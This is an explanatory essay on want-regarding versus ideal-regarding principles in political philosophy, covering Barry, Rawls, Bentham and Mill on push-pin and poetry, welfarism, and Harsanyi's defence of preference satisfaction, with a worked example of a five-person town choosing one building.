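# Want-regarding and ideal-regarding principles, and whether satisfying preferences is the right aim for social choice

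## What separates want-regarding from ideal-regarding principles

Want-regarding and ideal-regarding principles are two kinds of standard for judging laws, policies and institutions. Under a want-regarding principle, all that matters is how far people get what they want and how that satisfaction is distributed among them. Under an ideal-regarding principle, something besides these matters, such as human excellence, good character or a just relation between citizens. The distinction comes from political philosophy, but it also matters in economics, where analysts commonly rank policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. The underlying dispute is about whether a society choosing for all its members should aim to satisfy their preferences, or whether some things deserve public support regardless of how many people want them.

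The British political theorist Brian Barry introduced both terms in *Political Argument* (1965). Albert Weale's memoir for the British Academy, *Brian Michael Barry* (2010), describes the book as an attempt to classify political arguments as people made them in policy circles. Barry took his material from cost–benefit studies, US Supreme Court judgments and newspaper opinion pieces. The American philosopher John Rawls adopted the terms in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and they are now standard in the field.

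### Barry's definition

On Weale's account, a want-regarding argument takes people's wants as given, regardless of whether they are wise, vulgar or fine. It supports whichever policy would satisfy them as far as possible, or as far as possible within some limit on distribution. An ideal-regarding argument treats some state of society as desirable independently of what people want.

Barry illustrates the distinction with two principles about race. Non-discrimination is want-regarding because it holds that people should have a chance of satisfying their wants, whatever those wants are, and that neither skin colour nor sex should affect that chance. The view that the social integration of different races is desirable in itself is ideal-regarding because it holds that one way of living together is better whether or not people want it.

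The labels "want-regarding" and "ideal-regarding" apply to principles and reasons, and a policy alone does not show which kind of reason supports it. Suppose a city council votes to merge two racially separate school districts. One councillor supports the merger because the separate schools gave the children of one group worse teaching, and so a worse chance in life of getting what they want. This reason is want-regarding. A second councillor would support the merger even if the schools were equally good and every family were content with the separation, because she thinks a society whose races live apart is worse in itself. Her reason is ideal-regarding. The two would disagree about the merger only if the schools were equally good and the families were content.

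Want-regarding principles need not aim to maximise total satisfaction. Barry also divided principles into aggregative ones, which concern the total amount of satisfaction in a group, and distributive ones, which concern how it is shared, and want-regarding principles can be of either kind. He called equality a distributive notion and, in the same passage, "a distinctive want-regarding concept". The philosopher Danny Scoccia (1987), in *Autonomy, Want Satisfaction, and the Justification of Liberal Freedoms*, describes an extreme case, the maximin rule, which directs a society to raise the want-satisfaction of whoever has least. Scoccia thinks maximin gives too much weight to equality and too little to the total, and prefers a compromise, but this is a disagreement between want-regarding principles. A strict egalitarian and a strict maximiser can disagree about nearly every budget and still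 agree that the government should not concern itself with the content of people's wants.

### Rawls's restatement

A principle is want-regarding if it treats the overall amount of want-satisfaction and its distribution as the only relevant features of a society. Rawls defined ideal-regarding principles as all those that are not want-regarding.

This makes the class of ideal-regarding principles very large and varied. A principle that gives wants nine-tenths of the weight still belongs to it if it gives the rest to something else. The best-known member is perfectionism, the view that human excellence, in knowledge, art, character or activity, is good in itself and a proper aim of politics. Other members include integration for its own sake, obedience to divine law, the punishment of wrongdoers because they deserve it, and the protection of a wilderness that nobody visits. Rawls placed his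 own theory of justice in this class too, although he rejected perfectionism. Even a conclusive argument against perfectionism therefore does not establish that only wants matter.

Scoccia reads Barry as rejecting any principle on which something other than want-satisfaction has value in itself, and quotes his remark that such principles "can perhaps be sustained on a religious basis alone". That is a harsh verdict on such a varied class of principles. Many people with no religion value racial integration, or the survival of a species, for its own sake. They may be wrong to do so, but showing that would take an argument.

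### Wants, preferences, pleasure and utility

A want is an attitude to one state of affairs, while a preference compares two. Someone may want both tea and coffee but prefer tea. Public decisions usually depend on preferences, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another.

"Satisfaction" can mean either a feeling of contentment or the mere fact that the wanted thing has happened. Chris Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that a person's good consists in getting what he or she wants, gives the standard definition, on which a desire is fulfilled if the desired state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything. In a stock example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease, and you come to want very strongly that the stranger recover. The stranger later recovers, but you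 never meet again or hear of it. Your want has been satisfied in the factual sense, though you feel no different. Conversely, someone who wants a faithful spouse and never discovers that the spouse is unfaithful feels satisfied without getting what he or she wants.

By "preference satisfaction", economists and philosophers mean the factual kind, in which the world is as the person prefers it to be. The case of the stranger is a standard reason for doubting that this kind of satisfaction always benefits anyone.

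"Want" has a similar double meaning. Heathwood distinguishes finding a thing truly appealing from merely being disposed to try to get it. A man who goes to a committee meeting only out of duty wants to go in just the second sense. Anyone who infers wants from behaviour will pick up both kinds and have trouble telling them apart.

Pleasure complicates the boundary between Barry's two classes. Barry counted hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the best policy produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, as a want-regarding principle. Scoccia says flatly that this was an error, and on a strict reading of the definition he is right. People want many things besides pleasure, and a hedonist gives no weight to getting them unless somebody enjoys the result. A dying woman may prefer a clear head to comfort, and a hedonist who overrules her is not taking her wants as given. The gap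 narrows if pleasure is simply an experience that a person wants to be having, a theory Heathwood mentions, but even then wants about anything other than one's own experience don't count. Barry's grouping is still understandable, because hedonists and want-satisfiers are both indifferent to whether people get their satisfaction from poetry or from skittles, and perfectionists object to that indifference.

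The meaning of "utility" has shifted from feeling to preference, a change Heathwood traces among economists. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He wanted something measurable, so he proposed to get at those states through money. What someone will pay for a thing shows how much they want it, which in turn indicates how much good it will do them. Later economists kept the desires but dropped the states of consciousness. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate test of what is good for a person is that person's own wants and preferences. In this later usage, a utility is just a number that is higher for an option the person prefers, and it need not measure a feeling.

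### Social choice, welfarism and the Pareto principle

Social choice is the choice of laws, policies or institutions for a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the theory of social choice as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or levels of welfare, into one collective output.

Two ideas from this theory recur in arguments about want-regarding principles. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option is socially better. Welfarism is the broader view that two social states are equally good if each person has the same welfare in both. Morreau and Weymark (2016) explain in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that a welfarist ranks social alternatives only by people's well-being.

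Welfarism does not specify what well-being is. If well-being is preference satisfaction, a welfarist principle is want-regarding. But some philosophers hold that knowledge or friendship makes a person's life go better even if that person has no interest in either. A government that maximised well-being in this sense would be both welfarist and ideal-regarding. Economists so commonly treat well-being as preference satisfaction that people often use "welfarist" to mean "want-regarding", and this is usually harmless.

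### A town with money for one building

Suppose a town of five people can afford either a hall for push-pin, an old children's game played with pins, or a room for reading poetry. The pairing comes from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who remarked that, other things equal, push-pin is as good as poetry. Each resident has a score for each building, which measures how far it would satisfy that resident's wants. Assume for now that different people's scores are comparable, and that they cover only people's wants about their own lives, not wants about how their neighbours should live.

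| Building | Score of each of four residents | Score of the fifth resident | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-pin hall | 6 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Poetry room | 3 | 12 | 24 | 3 |

If the town adds up the scores, push-pin wins by 25 to 24. If it compares the worst-off person under each plan, as maximin requires, poetry wins by 3 to 1. Both rules are want-regarding. Poetry wins under maximin only because the worst-off person does better with it, not because the rule gives any weight to culture. Suppose we swap the names of the buildings and leave the numbers where they are, so that four residents score the poetry room at 6 and the fifth scores it at 1, while the push-pin hall gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 12. Poetry then has the higher total, and push-pin wins under maximin.

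A simple vote works the same way. Four of the five residents prefer the push-pin hall, so it wins by four to one, and if everyone reversed their preference, the poetry room would win by the same margin. Social choice theorists call this property neutrality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of vote in the right direction.

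A town council follows an ideal-regarding rule if it builds the poetry room whatever the scores are, because it considers poetry the worthier pursuit. It chooses the poetry room even when four out of five residents would get more of what they want from push-pin, and swapping the names doesn't change its choice.

The totals and minimums in the table assume that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons have no meaning. If he was right, the totals and minimums are meaningless too, and the town knows only that four people prefer one building and one person prefers the other. Morreau and Weymark point out that different rules need different comparisons: the utilitarian sum requires comparable gains and losses, and maximin requires comparable levels. In this town, the sum is more sensitive to how the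 fifth resident's scores are scaled. If those scores rise by a tenth, to 1.1 and 13.2, the totals become 25.1 for push-pin and 25.2 for poetry, so the winner changes. Maximin picks poetry until the fifth resident's scores have tripled. Even a want-regarding town that makes no judgment about the worth of poetry must therefore judge how its residents' scores compare.

### The invariance test

The swap of names gives a general test. We keep every person's satisfaction score fixed, change the kind of want behind the scores, and see whether the ranking of options changes. Under a want-regarding principle, the ranking never changes. An option that gives people scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 ranks the same whether they spend their time on push-pin, poetry or prayer. If the ranking does change, the principle is ideal-regarding.

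Most people who care about poetry would still let strong enough preferences for push-pin prevail, and the test has to be applied to these milder views with some care. Suppose a council adds up the scores and gives the poetry room a five-point bonus for its cultural value. With the original numbers poetry wins by 29 to 25, and after the swap it wins by 30 to 24. The winning list of scores changes from 3, 3, 3, 3, 12 to 6, 6, 6, 6, 1, so the test reveals the ideal. With a bonus of only half a point, push-pin wins by 25 to 24.5 before the swap, and poetry wins by 25.5 to 24 after it. The same list wins both times, so the council looks perfectly want-regarding. A closer case is needed to reveal the ideal. If the fifth resident's score for push-pin is lowered from 1 to 0, the totals tie at 24, and the half-point makes poetry win both before and after the swap. One change in the ranking of the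 lists is enough to show that a principle is ideal-regarding, but an unchanged ranking in a single case shows very little.

The scores also have to include everything that bears on people's wants. Someone who says that the poetry room will bring in visitors, or that the push-pin players will come to love poetry and be glad of it, is predicting different scores. That argument is want-regarding, whether or not it is a good one. A given score also has to stand for the same level of welfare every time it is used. Morreau and Weymark give the example of two people whose welfare is 40 and 70 under one policy and 50 and 50 under another. Everyone's welfare then falls by half, to 20 and 35 or 25 and 25. If the unit of measurement also halves, the original figures reappear, although both people are much worse off. A society might reasonably go by the total in good times and put the worst-off person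 first in bad ones, but it could not do this from the figures alone, because they are the same in both cases.

Some ideals have nothing to do with the kind of want being satisfied. For example, a rule might always rank an old building above a new one, whatever goes on inside. Swapping push-pin for poetry would not change that ranking, yet a building's age is neither an amount of want-satisfaction nor a way of distributing it. To show that this rule is ideal-regarding, one has to hold the scores fixed and vary the age. The full test varies everything except the scores. Social choice theory has a matching formal condition, which Morreau and Weymark call Strong Neutrality. It requires that the only features of the alternatives that may affect their ranking are the utilities people get from them.

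Strong Neutrality follows from two conditions that seem much more modest. The first, Pareto Indifference, requires a society to rank two options equally if each person is equally well off with either. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's scores for those two. Suppose a town ranks a push-pin hall above a poetry room. Now add a skating rink that gives each of the five residents the same score as the hall, and a chapel that gives each of them the same score as the poetry room. By the first condition, the rink ranks equally with the hall and the chapel ranks equally with the poetry room, so the rink ranks above the chapel. By the second, the rink still ranks above the chapel if people's scores for the hall and the poetry room change. The ranking therefore depends only on the two lists of scores, not on which buildings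 have them.

Anyone with an ideal will normally reject the first step, Pareto Indifference. The second councillor in the school case thinks that of two cities whose residents are equally satisfied, the integrated one is better, and Pareto Indifference rules that out. How much more she must give up depends on how much weight her ideal carries. If it only breaks ties between cities whose residents are equally satisfied, she can keep the Pareto principle and defer to any unanimous preference. If it has a fixed weight, like the five points for poetry, she must give up the Pareto principle too. If all five residents score push-pin at 6 and poetry at 5.5, the totals are 30 and 27.5, but the bonus raises poetry to 32.5. The town then builds a poetry room even though every resident would have preferred the push-pin hall.

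## Bentham and Mill on push-pin and poetry

Most people who know Bentham's remark about push-pin and poetry know John Stuart Mill's version, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", from *Bentham* (1838). In *The Rationale of Reward*, a book on how governments can use rewards to influence conduct, Bentham himself wrote, "Prejudice apart, the game of push-pin is of equal value" with music and poetry. Mill, who was raised a Benthamite and later revised the doctrine, was apparently quoting from memory, since he placed the line only "somewhere in his works".

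Mill's extra clause is fair to Bentham's principle. Bentham adds in his next sentence that push-pin is more valuable if it gives more pleasure, so he can't have meant that the two are equal however much pleasure each gives. The editor of the online text of *The Rationale of Reward* calls the misquotation charitable. But Mill's version leaves out Bentham's belief that push-pin has advantages of its own. The historian Emmanuelle de Champs, in a chapter of *Bentham and the Arts* (2020), edited by Julius, Quinn and Schofield, quotes a manuscript in which Bentham says that push-pin would be preferable to poetry if it amused people as much.

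The sentence in *The Rationale of Reward* also reached print indirectly. In the same volume, Philip Schofield, who directs the edition of Bentham's collected works, traces it to manuscripts of the 1770s. Bentham's Genevan friend Étienne Dumont turned these into a French book in 1811, and Richard Smith published an English translation in 1825. De Champs dates the manuscripts on reward later, to around 1782, and notes that Bentham wrote them in both French and English. Because the 1825 text passed through so many hands, little should depend on any single word in it. The argument is more reliable, since De Champs compared Dumont's chapters on the fine arts with the manuscripts and found them faithful. Dumont himself disagreed with Bentham, and said in a footnote that he could not accept that literary taste has no right or wrong.

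### Bentham's argument

Bentham was asking what governments should do for the arts and sciences. He classed music, poetry and painting as "amusement", along with games of every sort, and separated them from practical fields such as medicine. He still considered amusements useful, because he argued that anything that gives pleasure is useful, and that nothing therefore has a better claim to usefulness than the fine arts. But they are useful only to people who enjoy them, and only as far as they enjoy them. On this view, the value of an art is exactly proportional to the pleasure it gives, and Bentham dismissed any other ranking of the arts as "fanciful". His line about push-pin applies this principle to a deliberately humble example.

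He added that everybody can play push-pin, while only a few people enjoy poetry and music, and that push-pin is always innocent, which poetry often isn't. Bentham thought a poet always needs something false to work with, because a poet's job is to stir people's passions and prejudices, and exactness would ruin the effect. He allowed that a few noble writers had served both poetry and philosophy, but thought they did not make up for the mischief poetry had done.

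Bentham's complaint about falsehood was practical and did not depend on the ideal that truth is good in itself. In the manuscripts that de Champs quotes, he wrote that a happy life depends on accurate information and sound judgment, which poetry tends to damage. He was counting the harm that poetry does to people, as he would count the harm of drink. His factual claim is doubtful, since readers do not usually mistake a poem for a report, but it is consistent with counting only pleasure and pain.

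Bentham added that all innocent pastimes also do good by filling time that people might otherwise spend on drunkenness, slander or gambling. He credited the arts with creating much of the party opposed to war, since they gave idle and energetic men something else to do. Push-pin and solitaire have the same benefit. Bentham thought the Russian minister Potemkin was better occupied with solitaire than he would have been with the *Iliad*, which might have roused a taste for bloodshed.

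Bentham valued innocent pleasures, so his chapter attacks critics for the harm they do by spoiling them. The essayist Joseph Addison had ridiculed acrostics, puppet shows and poems printed in the shape of eggs or wings. According to Bentham, readers who accepted Addison's judgment lost pleasures they had enjoyed, and those who rejected it faced their companions' contempt. Bentham also criticised David Hume for praising a comedy that had made a popular kind of play ridiculous, because audiences lost an amusement and the playwrights who wrote such plays lost their reputations and income. Bentham would call a taste good only if it brought some useful result besides the pleasure, and bad only if it led to mischief.

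This reasoning is incomplete, because a critic who destroys one pleasure may also teach people another, and a full count would include both. Dumont partly saw this, and he disputed Bentham's facts while accepting his standard. In private notes that de Champs describes, he argued that hostile reviews brought larger audiences to the theatre and that authors had more to fear from being forgotten than from being criticised.

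Bentham concluded that rich nations need not spend public money on the arts of amusement, because individuals will pay for them in proportion to the pleasure they get. This claim is still central to disputes over arts subsidies. But Bentham did not oppose all public support for art. He admired the prizes that the Royal Society of Arts gave to artists and inventors, and he praised William Hogarth's *Gin Lane* engravings as a warning against drink. Malcolm Quinn, in *Bentham on Utility and Cultural Value* (2021), writes that Bentham's followers in Parliament obtained the money for Britain's first state-supported art school in 1837, as a political challenge to the Royal Academy and its aristocratic patrons.

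The remark about push-pin is best understood as a defence of equal counting. A given amount of pleasure counts the same whether a labourer gets it from a game or a scholar gets it from an ode. Schofield points out that this was politically significant, because members of the ruling classes used "good taste" to claim superiority over everyone else. Equal counting can favour either activity. Suppose the scores in the town of five now measure pleasure. Push-pin leads by 25 to 24 because four people enjoy it. If the fifth resident's pleasure in poetry rose from 12 to 14, poetry would lead by 26 to 25, and Bentham could object only on the basis of side effects.

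Bentham was indifferent to where people find their pleasure, which puts him on the want-regarding side of Barry's loose grouping. Mill seems to have given up that indifference.

### Mill's complaint in 1838

In his essay on Bentham, Mill objected that Bentham judged actions only by whether they were right or wrong, and ignored whether they were beautiful or lovable. Bentham could not bear to hear people speak of good and bad taste, and thought it insolent for one person to condemn another's. Mill replied that people's tastes reveal much about their characters, including whether they are wise or foolish, gentle or rough.

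That may be true, but it does not answer Bentham's point about value. We might learn something about a man from his love of puppet shows without counting his enjoyment for less when the town decides what to build. Mill had a better reply to the attack on poetry. He argued that all writing that tries to make people feel a truth has to press one point at a time, and that this involves some exaggeration.

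Mill was also fairer to Bentham than many later readers were. He said that music had been Bentham's favourite amusement throughout his life, and that the push-pin line was only a paradoxical way of saying what Bentham would equally have said of the things he valued most. Later accounts left out these qualifications. Schofield describes how the literary critic F. R. Leavis used Mill's essays to set utilitarianism against literature, and calls the push-pin passage the standard text for those who think Bentham a philistine. The philosopher G. E. Moore mistook Mill's wording for Bentham's own maxim, and Rawls later drew on the remark to set out his own position.

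### Mill's test of higher pleasures

Mill gave his fuller answer twenty-five years later, in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Critics had called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for pigs because it recognised no higher end than pleasure. Earlier utilitarians could reply that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and carry fewer risks than those of the body. Mill accepted this reply but thought it relied too much on circumstances. He argued that people consider quality as well as quantity when they judge anything else, and that it would be absurd to treat pleasure differently.

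Mill would determine which of two pleasures has the higher quality by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel a moral duty to, then it is the more desirable pleasure. If they prefer it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, then its quality outweighs quantity so far that quantity hardly matters. Where qualified judges disagree, the majority decides.

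Mill thought the judges would choose a way of life that uses their higher faculties, meaning intellect, imagination and moral feeling. He claimed that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. It is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", he wrote. The fool may disagree, but Mill's reply was that the fool knows only his own side of the comparison, while Socrates knows both. Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment. A person with few capacities can easily satisfy them all, while a person with many will always find happiness imperfect.

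Mill also pointed out that measuring the quantity of pleasure requires judges too. Only people who have felt both can say which of two pains is sharper, or whether a certain pleasure is worth a certain pain. If Bentham trusts their judgment about quantity, Mill saw no reason for him to distrust it about quality. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that the quantity of a pleasure is a matter of fact but its quality is mere prejudice.

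An obvious objection to Mill's test is that many educated people spend their evenings on something like push-pin. One of Mill's two answers was that people often give in to a nearer pleasure that they know to be less valuable, just as they ruin their health while knowing that health matters more. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility* (2010), concludes that Mill's test differs from what economists call revealed preference, in which a choice is enough to show what someone prefers. Under Mill's test, a judge who is tired of poetry can play push-pin for an hour and still consider poetry the more valuable pleasure.

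Mill's other answer concerns people who permanently abandon the higher pleasures. He believed that they had already lost the capacity to enjoy them, which he called "a very tender plant" that soon dies in most young people if their work and company do not keep it in use. This is plausible for many people, but it makes the test hard to fail. If settling on push-pin disqualifies a person as a competent judge, the remaining judges will all favor poetry whether or not it is better. Mill would need a way to show that a person still has the capacity for poetry without relying on her preference for it, but he did not set one out. He might ask, for example, whether she can still follow a difficult poem and be moved by it.

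It is also unclear how much a difference in quality is worth. Elijah Millgram, in *Liberty and the Higher Pleasures* (2008), takes Mill to mean that experienced judges prefer the higher pleasure lexically, so that no amount of the lower one can make up for losing it. If a town council applied this to everyone's pleasures together, one resident's mild enjoyment of poetry would outweigh any amount of fun at push-pin. Saunders thinks Mill was not committed to anything so extreme, and reads him as allowing quality and quantity to trade off, as when someone chooses between a little good wine and a lot of ordinary wine. "Higher" is then comparative, like "taller", so chess is higher than draughts, and draughts is higher than push-pin. Mill's wording fits this reading fairly well, because he says only that there may be some pairs of pleasures where no quantity of one could overturn the preference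 for the other.

### What the judges' preference does

Mill's test is want-regarding if the judges' preference makes poetry the higher pleasure, and ideal-regarding if their preference is only evidence that poetry already has a higher quality. Suppose the judges value a unit of pleasure from poetry at twice a unit from push-pin, so that the town's poetry room scores 48 against 25 for the push-pin hall. Now suppose that the judges, with all their faculties intact, come to prefer push-pin by the same margin. If their preference makes a pleasure higher, push-pin is now the higher pleasure and the hall scores 50 against 24. If their preference is only evidence, they may be mistaken, and the poetry room may still be the better choice.

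If poetry is more valuable only because experienced judges prefer it, the theory doesn't depend on any quality of poetry itself. The doubled weight goes to whatever experienced people want, so the view can remain want-regarding. But it does so only if the judges' verdict reflects what the other residents would themselves prefer if they knew both pleasures. Otherwise the council is satisfying the judges' wants at the residents' expense. Even if the verdict does reflect those preferences, the council is counting what people would want instead of what they do want, which stretches Barry's phrase about taking wants as given.

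Mill's majority rule makes this condition hard to meet. A resident might read poetry with pleasure for years and still prefer push-pin. She is a competent judge, but if most other judges prefer poetry, Mill's test ranks her favourite pleasure lower. A fully want-regarding test would have to let each experienced person's preference settle the matter for that person alone.

If the judges only detect a quality that exists independently of their verdict, the view is ideal-regarding. It gives extra weight to some satisfactions because of what they are, so it fails the test of swapping the names. If poetry always counts double, the poetry room wins by 48 to 25 before the swap and by 50 to 24 after it.

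Some of Mill's language suggests that the judges' preference is all there is to quality. He offers their preference as the only possible answer to what he means by a difference in quality, and says that their verdict "must be admitted as final". Saunders replies that a verdict can be final without being right, since the highest court can make a mistake even though nobody can appeal against its decision. He compares the judges to a jury, which tries to discover whether the defendant is guilty but does not make him guilty by its verdict.

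David Brink's Stanford Encyclopedia entry, *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, gives most weight to Mill's explanation that the judges choose as they do chiefly from a "sense of dignity". Following the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green, Brink argues that people with this sense prefer the higher activities because they already see value in them. He compares Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious. If they do, their love can't be what makes it pious. Brink concludes that Mill is most consistent when read as a perfectionist, for whom happiness consists in exercising our higher capacities.

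The passage on dignity proves less than Brink and Green suggest. A sense of dignity may explain why people want something without showing that the thing has dignity, and a want-regarding council can count a preference without endorsing the reason for it. Mill invited readers to explain the preference as they pleased, and mentioned pride and the love of liberty as alternatives. His comparison with quantity is better evidence. When experienced people say which of two pains is sharper, they report a difference that their judgment did not create. Mill said their judgment of quality deserves the same respect, which suggests he took it to be a report as well.

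John Skorupski, reviewing Brink's book *Mill's Progressive Principles*, agrees that Mill's appeals to preference are "epistemic, not constitutive", meaning that preferences are evidence of what is valuable but don't make it valuable. But he denies that this makes Mill a perfectionist of Brink's kind. He argues that the object of a pleasure is part of the pleasure itself, so a hedonist can consistently let the object affect how desirable the pleasure is. This may answer the charge that Mill abandoned hedonism, but it doesn't make him want-regarding, because Skorupski's Mill still ranks equal amounts of pleasure by their kind, which Bentham refused to do.

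Brink, Saunders and Skorupski disagree about what Mill thought pleasure and happiness were, but all three treat the judges' preference as evidence of which pleasures are better. That seems the better reading, though Mill's text does not settle it. If it is right, Mill still wrote in terms of pleasures but included an ideal in how he weighed them.

### How far apart Bentham and Mill were

Some scholars think the contrast between Bentham and Mill owes much to the misquotation. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the "Quality" of Pleasures*, points out that Bentham did not use the word "quantity" in the push-pin passage. In his main work on morals and legislation, Bentham said he preferred "value" because "quantity" left out things that matter in assessing a pleasure or pain. He also listed quality among the features of a punishment that a legislator should consider. Vergara adds that Mill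 was asking which pleasures make an individual's life happiest, while Bentham was asking which pastimes do most for a society. Poetry could be better for someone who has learned to love it, while push-pin does more good overall because more people can play.

This removes some of the supposed contradiction. It shows that Bentham recognised different kinds of pleasure and pain, and that comparing two lives need not settle how two public buildings compare. It doesn't show that he gave one kind extra weight. For punishments, "quality" covers features other than intensity, duration and the like, and a legislator can consider these features without thinking any pain nobler than another.

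Vergara is less convincing when suggesting that Bentham did not really rate push-pin as highly as poetry. The reason given is that the fine arts had drawn powerful men away from war. But Bentham said that all the arts and sciences, without distinction, bring this kind of benefit, and he had put games among the arts of amusement. His preference for Potemkin's solitaire over the *Iliad* also suggests that he did not rank poetry above games.

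How far Mill departs from Bentham depends largely on whether quality makes a pleasure more pleasant. Vergara thinks it does, and that Mill's complaint against earlier utilitarians was mostly about emphasis, since they agreed that intellectual pleasures were better as pleasures but argued for them chiefly from their good effects. If quality is part of how pleasant something is, Bentham could include it in his own count. But Mill's judges sometimes choose a pleasure that they know will bring more discontent, which is hard to explain if they are only choosing the more pleasant option. Saunders goes further and argues that the two men agreed only verbally that happiness is pleasure, because Bentham meant a state of mind by "pleasure", while Mill probably meant an enjoyable activity, such as reading or punting.

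Bentham and Mill also differed about how far people's tastes can change. Bentham took it as given that few people enjoy poetry, and counted push-pin's wider appeal in its favour. Mill thought nothing in nature prevented everyone born in a civilised country from having enough education to take an intelligent interest in art, poetry and history. He blamed bad schooling and bad social arrangements for most people's lack of interest. Mill did not argue for public spending on poetry in that chapter. But if he was right, what people will now pay for shows only what they have had the chance to learn to enjoy, and Bentham's case for leaving the arts to private buyers is much weaker.

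## The case for counting only what people want

Bentham and Mill disagreed about how to weigh pleasures, but both thought pleasure was what mattered. Many later utilitarians, and most economists, replaced it with preference. In *Preferences*, a collection of philosophical essays, Fehige and Wessels (1998) state a very pure form of the resulting view, that morality is all about welfare and welfare is all about preferences. They admit that some of their colleagues find this belief unsound and old-fashioned. The book opens with a challenge from the American philosopher William James, who asked why we should not satisfy, for its own sake, any demand that any creature makes, however slight. He thought the only possible objection was that some other creature wanted the opposite.

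James's challenge puts the burden of proof on anyone with an ideal. Everybody recognises "someone wants this" as a reason of some kind, so anyone who thinks there are other reasons has to say what they are. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) separate the claim that nothing matters unless somebody wants it from the claim that it matters exactly as much as people want it. Even if James was right about the first claim, a want-regarding principle also needs the second. A council could refuse to build anything that nobody wants and still give a mild wish for a library more weight than a strong wish for a casino. Sen and Williams admit that this position is awkward, because a library could be very valuable while one resident faintly wants it and worthless as soon as she stops.

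### From pleasure to preference

In a 1977 essay, which Sen and Williams reprinted, the economist John Harsanyi gave a psychological reason for abandoning hedonism. Hedonists assumed that people act only to gain pleasure and avoid pain, which Harsanyi thought was outdated. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend's pleasure, not her own. People who want to solve a problem or win a game seem to want the thing itself, not just the feeling that comes with it. Harsanyi saw no reason to assume in a moral theory that they are all after pleasure. This is a good argument against hedonism as psychology, but it doesn't show that people benefit whenever they get what they want. For example, it doesn't show that you benefit when a stranger you hoped would recover does so without your ever hearing of it.

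Preferences also seemed easier to measure. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* describes how the behaviourism of the early twentieth century made any talk of "numbers in the head" suspect. An order of preference was more respectable because people's choices reveal it. But an order gives only ranks. It can show that Ann prefers a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home, but not whether she finds the film nearly as good as the concert or barely better than staying in.

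In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to work out these distances from choices between lotteries. On a scale where the concert is 1 and the evening at home is 0, the film gets 0.7 if Ann is indifferent between the film for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the concert and a 30 percent chance of staying home. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so a scale from 10 to 20 with the film at 17 would do just as well.

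Critics said that such numbers measure only how people feel about gambling. Harsanyi replied that they help explain why people gamble. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, winning must matter to him roughly a thousand times as much as losing his stake, although the prize is only 200 times as large. Perhaps he needs a deposit for a car and would hardly miss the $5.

Harsanyi also rejected G. E. Moore's "ideal utilitarianism", which aimed to maximise mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in philosophy, friendship and the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi objected that people do not live for such states, that nobody could prove they should, and that Moore had no clear way of telling which states qualify. The last objection is the strongest. The demand for proof is less convincing, since Harsanyi could not easily prove that we should satisfy people's preferences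 either.

### Authority, knowledge and neutrality

Harsanyi's principle of "preference autonomy" holds that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. He granted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, but he thought this made sense only as a conflict within their own preferences. Suppose a man leaves a law firm to keep bees, and his brother tells him it will be bad for him. If the brother means that the beekeeper will miss the money and wish he had stayed, he is appealing to the beekeeper's own preferences. But the brother may mean that beekeeping is a poor life even for someone who knows all the facts and still wants it. Harsanyi would then ask what supports this judgment apart from the brother's taste. For the same reason, he would correct mistaken preferences before counting them and leave out hostile ones.

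A perfectionist will answer that the brother's judgment depends on what a good human life is, so Harsanyi has posed a challenge but not proved his view. A weaker, related principle is easier to defend than preference autonomy. In Fehige and Wessels's collection, the philosopher David Velleman starts from the maxim that "ought" implies "can" and argues that nothing is good for a person who lacks the capacity to care about it. This principle would rule out pushing poetry on someone who could never come to care for it, but it would allow music lessons for a child who doesn't want them yet.

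"Authority" can also mean the right to decide, whether or not one decides well. The beekeeper may be making a mistake, but he is entitled to make it. Many people will find this more attractive than the claim that he can't be wrong. This right is a reason to leave him alone, but it doesn't help a council decide how much his love of bees should count when it divides up the common land.

The argument from knowledge is that people know things about their own lives that officials often have to guess at, and it does not depend on any theory of what is good for people. A council knows what a building costs, but it may have to guess whether a resident works nights, has bad knees or still plays push-pin. When officials guess, they tend to rely on their own tastes. Harsanyi gave the example of a man who loathes seafood and so underestimates how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish. He thought sensible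 people seldom make such an obvious mistake but do make subtler ones of the same sort, especially about people they know little about. Officials are prone to these subtler mistakes because they decide for thousands of people and know little about nearly all of them.

This is a good reason to ask people what they want, or to let them choose for themselves, as long as they do know better. A resident can tell whether she would enjoy a swimming pool, but an engineer is a better judge of whether the roof will hold. The argument also counts against a council that cares only about wants but does all the calculating itself. It has to estimate how strongly each resident wants each thing, on a common scale, which is at least as hard as guessing what they want.

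The argument from neutrality concerns fairness between citizens. All five residents of the town pay for its one building. If the council builds the poetry room because poetry is the worthier pursuit, it spends the push-pin players' money on the basis of a judgment about their lives that they reject. Under a want-regarding rule, the losers also pay for something they didn't want, but the council can justify its choice without telling them that their way of life is second-rate. They lost because other people's wants outweighed theirs, and with different numbers they would have won.

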